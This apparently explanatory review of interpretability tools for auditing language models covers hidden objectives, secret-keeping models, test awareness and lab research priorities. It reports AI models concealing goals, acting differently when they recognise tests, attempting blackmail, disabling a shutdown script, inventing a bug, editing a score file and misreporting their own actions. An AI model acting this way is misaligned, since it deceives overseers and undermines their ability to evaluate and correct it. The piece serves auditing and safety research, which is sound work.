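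Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams succeeded, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier successes on this task depended on access to the training data. They cite a study in which auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the documents about the Oxford paper. The first SAE may have worked as a search index for incriminating documents, or an SAE may learn entries only for concepts that are common in its training text. Either way, the agents' success is poor evidence for superposition, the account that SAEs rely on.

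In their own version of the contest, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text only. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original study. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

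In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. At a 12% success rate per run, ten runs would include at least one success 72% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones.

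Some features of the design favour the NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable, but it favours tools that provide such evidence.

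The NLA's verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already been trained on the documents about the Oxford paper. It could have found only "chocolate in a recipe" in an activation and added the link to reward models from that training. An auditor may not mind where the secret comes from, but the NLA's win doesn't prove that the activation contained the link. It also doesn't favour any of the four accounts, because all of them allow an activation to hold information that can be put into words.

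The J-lens gives a partial check, because it has no verbaliser that could add knowledge of its own. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the start of the same model's answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither word in the model with it. The objective therefore affects the middle layers in a form that the logit lens cannot decode. This counts against the simplest refinement account, in which every layer holds a rough version of the output. It isn't evidence of step-by-step composition, though, since the model doesn't need either concept to multiply two numbers.

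Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data mostly searched the fine-tuning data, where they expected misalignment to come from, and overlooked the documents about the Oxford paper. When agents had only the pretraining text, an NLA gave no advantage over searching.

### Secrets and prefilled answers

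Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another followed an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Another answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. The researchers used smaller language models as auditors and told them what kind of secret to look for. For the gender model, the auditors only had to choose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

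The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related technique makes the model write the user's next message, on the theory that secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant's role. Even when the auditor asked about the secret directly, these techniques worked more than 90% of the time on the Base64 and gender models. They did badly at revealing the secret word, because training had suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked notably better.

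The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less. As a control, the researchers gave auditors readings from the original model, before it learned the secret. These didn't help, except slightly for Base64, which the original model could already partly decode, so the useful signal came from the secret itself. The white-box tools did worse on direct questions, probably because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, and the tools can only detect the secret when it is active.

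Prefilling makes no assumption about how a transformer computes, so its success supports none of the accounts. It shows that the concealment was shallow, since a few words at the start of an answer could undo it. The logit lens's success shows that intermediate states resembled outputs closely enough to reveal secrets that one word can name, but the instructions and hidden goals that worry auditors are often more complicated. Cywiński and colleagues also found that lists of tokens helped more than descriptions of SAE entries, which were often too broad.

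### Black-box tools lead on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each planted behaviour. They planted the behaviour by training the model on either 3,000 chats that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats, or 40,000 documents that describe it. They trained the model not to confess either by having it imitate evasive answers or by using a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

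With only a chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used an extra language model to write many varied prompts, run them and return the results. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the tool had the model continue raw text, 53.2% when it had the model write the user's messages and 51.6% when it prefilled the start of the model's reply. When the agent had the same three techniques without the extra model, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried that technique.

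Text completion with help worked in more than 80% of runs with document-trained models. This is because those models learned about their behaviour from raw documents, so they tend to reproduce the documents' contents when they continue raw text. The result depends on the training format and isn't evidence for or against any of the four accounts.

The white-box tools were the logit lens, an SAE, activation oracles (which answer questions about an activation) and two kinds of steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model answers. The table gives their average effect.

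| How the behaviour was trained in | Training against confession | Change in success rate from adding a white-box tool (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger method | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | Stronger method | −3.8 |

The tools' effects varied widely around the average. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. It lowered scores by 11 points on the models in the first row, so the other four tools must have raised them by about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best overall, while the logit lens and SAE helped little on any type of model.

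The SAE did help in one case, a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. It raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, because entries about regulation gave the agent a topic to ask about. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The researchers had used this model to tune their tools, so it was a favourable case. The SAE was a convenient source of ideas here, much as Nanda describes its best use, but searching the model's answers for unusual topics might have worked as well. On a model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to software tests, the SAE found entries about programming problems, but the agent still failed to guess the behaviour.

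Despite these results, the activations may still have contained information about the behaviours. The SAE and logit lens read a single layer on 50 generic prompts, so they would miss a behaviour that those prompts didn't trigger. For example, one model praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other users normally. None of the white-box tools helped expose this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

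Black-box tools aren't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also expect more capable agents to use their tools better, so the ranking from Haiku 4.5 may not hold for stronger auditors.

### Fine-tuning leaves readable traces

The main doubt about these contests is that a planted behaviour may be unusually easy to read from the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models with planted facts or behaviours. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour, then computed the average difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

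δ_j = average of (h_j in the fine-tuned model − h_j in the original)

Here h_j is the residual stream at token j. Whatever the two models share cancels out, leaving what fine-tuning added regardless of the text. Anthropic likens this general approach, called model diffing, to tools that show programmers only the changed lines of a program.

The researchers decoded δ_j into tokens and also used it to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a baking guide. An agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that had the results but asked no questions identified it in 82%, and an agent that had 50 questions but no results identified it in 39%.

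The likely cause is overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by favouring baking whatever the input. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the activation's component along δ_j with the original model's value. The loss rose on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, fell on ordinary text. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

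The white-box method that won here assumes only that a direction in activation space can represent a subject. Adding the same vector everywhere requires neither a circuit nor superposition, so the result is stronger evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about how transformers compute.

Traces of this kind may also explain other white-box successes. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found white-box tools unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. They later added ten unrelated training examples for each one that taught the secret, and the advantage shrank. The same concern applies to Shone and Dunlap's use of individual neurons to find planted behaviours. If fine-tuning pushes the model towards one subject all the time, neurons for that subject will stand out even if they play no part in the behaviour.

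The J-lens results on a model trained to cheat at coding tasks are also hard to interpret. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared near the start of the model's answers. But Gurnee and colleagues found many of these words at an earlier checkpoint, after the model had trained on documents about cheating and before it had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The lens may have detected the subject of the documents rather than an intention to deceive. The signal did at least disappear on requests unrelated to coding.

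Adding unrelated text to the training data can reduce the traces. Minder and colleagues found that one such text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average score was too low to count as identifying the subject. The added text also weakened the planted facts, especially in a Llama model. But white-box tools still helped on several of the secret-keeping models after Cywiński and colleagues used this method, so traces can't account for all of the tools' success.

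AuditBench offers some indirect evidence that white-box tools rely on traces. The tools barely helped on its demonstration-trained models, where half the training chats were ordinary ones, but helped more on some of the document-trained models. The two kinds of training also differ in other ways, which could explain this result.

If white-box tools work better on planted behaviours than on natural ones, black-box tools may lead by even more on natural behaviours than they do on AuditBench. This argument is limited, because document training also makes text completion look better than it might on a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that natural behaviours may be more diffuse than planted ones and recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

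### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Auditors don't know in advance which behaviours a real model has, so they have to check each finding by another method. According to Nanda, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it had often recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user. They subtracted this vector to make the model treat the tests as real use, then repeated their evaluations. Nanda stresses that this simple method worked while the field's more ambitious attempts at reverse engineering contributed little. The method requires only that test awareness correspond roughly to a direction in the model's activations.

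Gurnee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the J-lens. In their test, the model read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to artificial situations.

| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
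|---|---|---|
| The model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The intervention shows that the readings reflected something the model used. But the 28 tokens include "fals" and "sham", so removing them may also have weakened the model's general processing of falsehood. Removing 28 unrelated directions would be a useful control. In 93% of runs, the altered model still declined to blackmail anyone, usually on ethical grounds, so test awareness was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

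### NLAs in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began answering in Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts with different languages, the descriptions consistently named the language the model later used and almost never any other.

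This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The search is a strong check because it doesn't depend on reading activations, although only retraining without the examples could prove that they caused the problem. The case is also good evidence against the doubt about readable traces, since nobody planted the behaviour. However, training on a batch of similar faulty examples resembles narrow fine-tuning more than the gradual development of a goal does.

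In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used its own result. An attribution graph supported this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91, already active on the original problem, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output. This gives the circuit account some support, since the graph shows an early result influencing a later answer. The NLA was a convenient way to find the explanation, but it could not have shown that connection by itself.

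Test awareness is harder to check because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model recognised a test. Anthropic reports that this flagged 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

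A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 readings does, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If 0.5% of readings were independent false alarms, 22% of transcripts would count as aware. The result for real conversations implies a false-alarm rate below about 0.02% on that kind of text, but benchmark questions could cause more false alarms. The researchers therefore rewrote test prompts to look more realistic without changing the task. In all eleven evaluations, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness also moved the measure in the expected direction.

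The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than could be identified from the model's written remarks, because 50 tokens cover little of a long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use it to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

NLAs also suggested that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was thinking about how to mislead a grader. The model had used macros against instructions, then added a line to its code falsely stating that it had not. A follow-up experiment used Opus 4.6 instead. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steering with the difference made odd answers more common. This shows that the descriptions can capture a belief about rewards, but it is only indirect evidence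 about Mythos Preview. The Opus result was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### J-lens readings without an intervention

Gurnee and colleagues describe several other cases from audits of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic, the model ignored them, and the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, it decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model made that decision and "fake" before the model's text mentioned any deception. When Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system, the lens showed "manipulation".

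The main check in these cases is that the words fit what the model did next. The blackmail test is the only production-model case in which the researchers removed the concepts to see whether the behaviour changed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* warns that it is easy to read too much into results explained after the fact.

In a case much like the rigged calculator, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value, and the lens showed "hiding". But the word appeared before the tool had returned anything, so it can't have referred to the wrong output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the word "hiding" could easily have reported a plan to deceive. In the calculator case, NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente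 and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

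## Choosing tools when the accounts disagree

Scored audits show which tools find planted behaviours, but an auditor examining an unfamiliar model doesn't know what hidden behaviours it has or which tool will find them. The auditor therefore has to judge each tool by the assumptions about the model on which it depends. For most tools, one of the four accounts makes those assumptions plausible and another gives a reason to doubt them.

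### What each tool assumes

| Tool | What it assumes | Account that supports this | Account that undermines it | Check that would expose a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenses | One fixed map can turn an intermediate state into relevant words | Refinement, mainly in later layers | Circuit: a partial result need not resemble any output | Questions with a known unspoken middle step, then a swap of that concept |
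| NLAs | A text that lets a second model rebuild the activation is also true | None in particular | Superposition: a small but important direction adds little to the score | Edit the text, steer with the difference and see whether behaviour changes as predicted |
| Probes | A concept is a direction, and the labelled examples resemble the real cases | Superposition | Circuit: the model may hold the information without using it | New examples that lack the wording of the old ones |
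| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary contains the concepts the model uses | Superposition | Circuit: later layers may use different units | Retrain from another random start; put the reconstruction back into the model |
| Neuron reading | Each neuron has one main job, and its label covers it | Lookup-table | Superposition | Near-miss sentences, both signs of activation, and ablation of groups |
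| Circuit tracing | A few parts produce the behaviour and keep their roles on other prompts | Circuit | Refinement: many layers each add a little | Search for damaging parts outside the circuit; predict a new failure |
| Ablation | The damage from removing a part equals its role | Circuit | Refinement: later layers make up the loss | Compare the damage with the part's direct contribution; remove several parts together |
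| Editing | A fact has a location, and a changed answer means a changed record | Lookup-table | Refinement: any layer can outweigh the old record | Ask in other formats; retrain briefly on related facts and see whether the old one returns |
| Behavioural testing | Tested inputs resemble real ones, and the model acts the same on both | Refinement, weakly, since it involves no dormant parts | Lookup-table and circuit | Plant a rare behaviour and see whether the tests find it |

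Putting an SAE's reconstruction back into the model can damage its predictions more than the reported rise in loss suggests. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made the predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Most papers had reported the rise in loss on a linear scale, which hides the problem because going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda replied that converting loss to compute is hard to do well. The estimate also concerns the SAEs of 2024, so an auditor should repeat the measurement on the SAE being used.

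A probe can score well on a benchmark and still miss much of the behavior it is meant to detect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The same concern applies to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which reports probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating. Before relying on these probes, an auditor should check how well they detect kinds of cheating that were absent from their training examples.

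### Inferences that the accounts block

Ablating a single part can understate its role because of self-repair. Removing parts together avoids this, but a 64-layer model has 2,016 pairs of layers and 41,664 triples, so the auditor needs some way to choose which to remove. A large direct contribution combined with a small ablation effect is a good reason to suspect self-repair. This comparison will miss a part that acts only through other parts, so the auditor needs path patching to find it.

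Because of superposition, an auditor also can't conclude that a concept is absent just because no neuron is labelled with it. Suppose a concept shifts each of 400 neurons by a quarter of a standard deviation. The shift would be too small to notice in any one neuron, so none of the 400 labels would include the concept. But if the neurons otherwise vary independently, their sum shifts by 0.25 × √400 = 5 standard deviations, which a probe or a later layer could detect almost without error. To claim that the concept is absent, the auditor would need to know that this particular concept isn't in superposition. That doesn't follow even if Linsefors is right that most MLP neurons are free of superposition, and even Cammarata's favourable audit left 2–4% of poles unexplained.

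Reading connections from the weights, by contrast, shows too many. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that features have to share the residual stream's limited dimensions, so two features can have a strong connection in the weights without ever being active together. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many such unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku across millions of tokens. An auditor who worries about rare inputs can't safely discard these connections as noise, since an unusual prompt might activate both features at once.

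On the lookup-table account, sampled behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model handles rare inputs. A random sample with no failures puts an upper bound only on the failure rate for inputs of the same kind, and the model may behave normally on inputs close to a trigger. A deliberate search is more likely than sampling to find a trigger. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers how to assess a model's risk if one's own livelihood depended on it, and chooses large, diverse teams of people and AIs who try to expose the model's weaknesses. If such a team finds nothing, the result can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of the possible triggers the team would have thought of.

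Individual circuit findings are often convincing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Circuits Updates – November 2025*, studied 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers perfectly. When the user announced a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced this drop to features for harm and refusal that together reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering 87% of the lost accuracy.

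That is strong evidence about these questions, but it doesn't show how the model withholds information in an essay or a program. Even with a hundred circuits like this one, each explaining one behaviour, the auditor couldn't say what share of the model's behaviour they cover, because nobody has a complete list. The explained behaviours are also the ones on which tracing worked, so they are probably simpler than the rest. In a companion post to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team calls interpretability "weak at being complete or precise". The team proposes looking for evidence that incriminates or clears a model in a specific incident, rather than trying to prove that a model is aligned.

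### A worked audit: does the model recognise the test?

The figures in this example are invented. A new model behaves well in all 400 runs of a safety test, but the auditor suspects that it recognises the test even though its outputs never mention one. Before starting, the auditor writes down the decision that depends on the answer, which is whether the developer may count the 400 clean runs as evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The audit begins with the tools that take the least time and assume the least about the model's internals.

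The auditor first reads the transcripts, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model mentions a test in 8 of the 400 runs. This is weak evidence about whether the model recognises tests, although a high count would have settled the question immediately. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this written reasoning but warns that doing so misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. That opportunity may already be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

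Reading the model's reasoning is still the right first step, because sometimes it is enough. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment where Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal and was told it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need white-box tools.

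Next, the auditor rewrites the 400 prompts to look more realistic without changing the task, and the model misbehaves in 3 runs. This is only weak evidence that the rewritten prompts have a higher failure rate, because if the two rates were equal, all three failures would still fall among the rewritten prompts one time in eight. The auditor could have stopped here if there had been 40 failures, since that would show that the clean result on the original prompts doesn't carry over to realistic ones, whatever the reason. If there had been no failures, the auditor still wouldn't know whether the rewritten prompts looked like tests too.

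The third step is to read the activations. An NLA suits this step because the auditor doesn't have to guess the right word in advance. The auditor first runs the NLA on prompts that openly announce a test and on real conversations.

| Text | Transcripts in which the NLA describes a test |
|---|---|
| Prompts that announce a test | 80% |
| Original safety test | 30% |
| Rewritten safety test | 12% |
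| Real conversations | 1% |

The model probably recognises the original test in some runs, and rewriting the test seems to have removed some of the cues. The 80% hit rate is optimistic because those prompts contain the word "test", which the NLA may just be repeating. If the NLA had missed most of the announced tests, the auditor could not infer anything from a missing flag elsewhere. Its flags would also be uninformative if it had flagged real conversations as often as the safety test. In either case, the auditor should drop the NLA for this question and try a probe.

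The auditor still doesn't know whether recognition affects the model's behaviour, so the fourth step is an intervention. The auditor subtracts the model's activations on realistic prompts from its activations on test-like ones, using prompts from outside the safety test. The auditor then subtracts the resulting vector from the model's activations during the original test, and repeats the run with random vectors of the same size. The model misbehaves in 24 of 400 runs with the targeted vector and in 2 of 400 with the random ones, so recognition was probably suppressing misbehaviour. If misbehaviour had increased similarly with both, that would have suggested general damage to the model. If it had increased with neither, either recognition doesn't matter here or the vector didn't capture it, and the auditor could have tried a few other layers and strengths before giving up.

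In the real audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same kind of intervention raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%, according to Nanda and colleagues, who say it only partly removed the problem. The 8% is a rate under steering on those tests, not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

In the invented case, the auditor can stop after the intervention, because the developer can no longer count the clean runs as evidence and more readings would not change that. Tracing a circuit would be worthwhile only if the developer wanted to know which cue showed the model it was being tested, and removing suspected cues one at a time might answer that sooner.

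The auditor should also decide in advance when to stop if the audit finds nothing. Nanda and colleagues aim to learn within two weeks whether a line of research is working, and an audit could use a similar limit. If the tools have not detected recognition by then, the report should say so and give their hit rates, but it should not claim that the model is unaware. If no tool passed its calibration, the question is still open, and the developer should not rely on the test.

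### Why two alarms can be worth little more than one

An auditor may be tempted to strengthen a doubtful reading by finding a second tool that agrees. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of models have some hidden property. Each of two tools detects it in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm on 5% of those that don't. After one alarm, the chance that the model has the property is

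0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 14%

If the tools make their errors independently, an alarm from the second tool multiplies the odds by another 16 (0.80/0.05), which raises the chance from 14% to 72%. If the second tool always repeats the first, the chance stays at 14%. The table also gives two cases in between, in which the second tool sometimes copies the first and is otherwise independent.

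| How often the second tool copies the first | Both raise an alarm, property present | Both raise an alarm, property absent | Chance of the property after two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |
| 1 case in 10 | 66% | 0.73% | 48% |
| Half of cases | 72% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Always | 80% | 5% | 14% |

Independent tools rarely raise false alarms together, so if one tool even occasionally copies the other's result, copying causes most of their joint false alarms. Copying also makes clean results weaker evidence. Two clean results lower the chance of a problem from 1% to 0.04% if the tools are independent, but only to 0.2% if one repeats the other.

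Interpretability tools can share errors in many ways. The J-lens, R-lens and J++ lens are versions of one formula. An NLA and a lens that read the same layer can both pick up a suspicious word from the prompt. A neuron label made by decoding the neuron's output vector with the J-lens inherits the J-lens's mistakes. Even tools with nothing in common can agree because the same language model interprets both outputs and fits them to a hypothesis it has already generated.

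An auditor can measure how much two tools' false alarms overlap by running both on harmless examples. Among 2,000 of them, the first tool should raise about 100 false alarms. If the second tool flags about 5 of those 100, the two are close to independent on that kind of text. If it flags 50, the second alarm adds little evidence. The best check on a tool is a method that fails for different reasons. To check a reading of the activations, an auditor could look for a change in behaviour or search the training data, like the search that found faulty examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's answers in the wrong language. Google DeepMind's team likewise values tools that use a model's internals because their errors are less correlated with those of behavioural tests.

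### What the laboratories do now

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now measures progress on proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a safety goal. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mostly by how well they traded reconstruction error against sparsity. The team could not tell from those scores whether SAEs were useful, but it could from practical tasks. On Sonnet 4.5's test awareness, for example, SAEs did no better than simple steering. The team now advises researchers to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more complex, though it welcomes complex methods that demonstrably do better.

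The team thinks probes could be useful for monitoring. Probes reuse activations the model already computes, so a developer can run them on everything and reserve slower investigations for what they flag.

Anthropic followed a year later. In the statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully explaining neural networks and towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning has become less informative. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team will concentrate on monitoring misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will also do basic research on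 how models think and generalise.

Anthropic says monitors that inspect a model's activations can already help catch problems that black-box monitoring may miss, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A developer should therefore keep the other checks even when these monitors flag nothing.

### The case for continuing to seek full explanations

The new priorities leave auditors without a way to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Evidence about specific incidents can show that a model did something wrong and why, but no amount of it can rule out such a mechanism. A full explanation of the model could in principle do so, but none of the tools in the table can.

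Potts also argues that developers should rely mainly on behavioural tests for now, but that these tests will start to fail as the stakes rise and the scenarios become more adversarial, so developers should invest in interpretability before then. Potts compares a field without deep theories to structural engineers working without models of wind shear, but concedes that interpretability had no clear safety success as of August 2025. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 has since provided one, although it used a simple vector rather than a deep theory.

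The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues against the pragmatic approach on the grounds that when researchers must beat black-box methods on a metric, the work that survives may not be the work that produced understanding. It cites NLAs as a failure because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and because the verbaliser can invent the very thoughts an auditor wants to monitor. The first half of this complaint is well founded, but the second is too strong, because interventions have confirmed some NLA descriptions.

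A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and asked readers to imagine Newton trying to justify mechanics in advance by its applications. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want part of the field to continue with basic science. But they think too many researchers already choose basic science because they enjoy it, and they say their own team disagrees about the right balance.

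Some of the more ambitious research continues at the same companies. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on readable neurons. At Anthropic, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study the connections that obscure a model's real circuits. They score each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the predictions. If researchers could reliably identify the useless connections, they could hope to remove them and read the rest as a description of the whole model, including its behavior on untested inputs.
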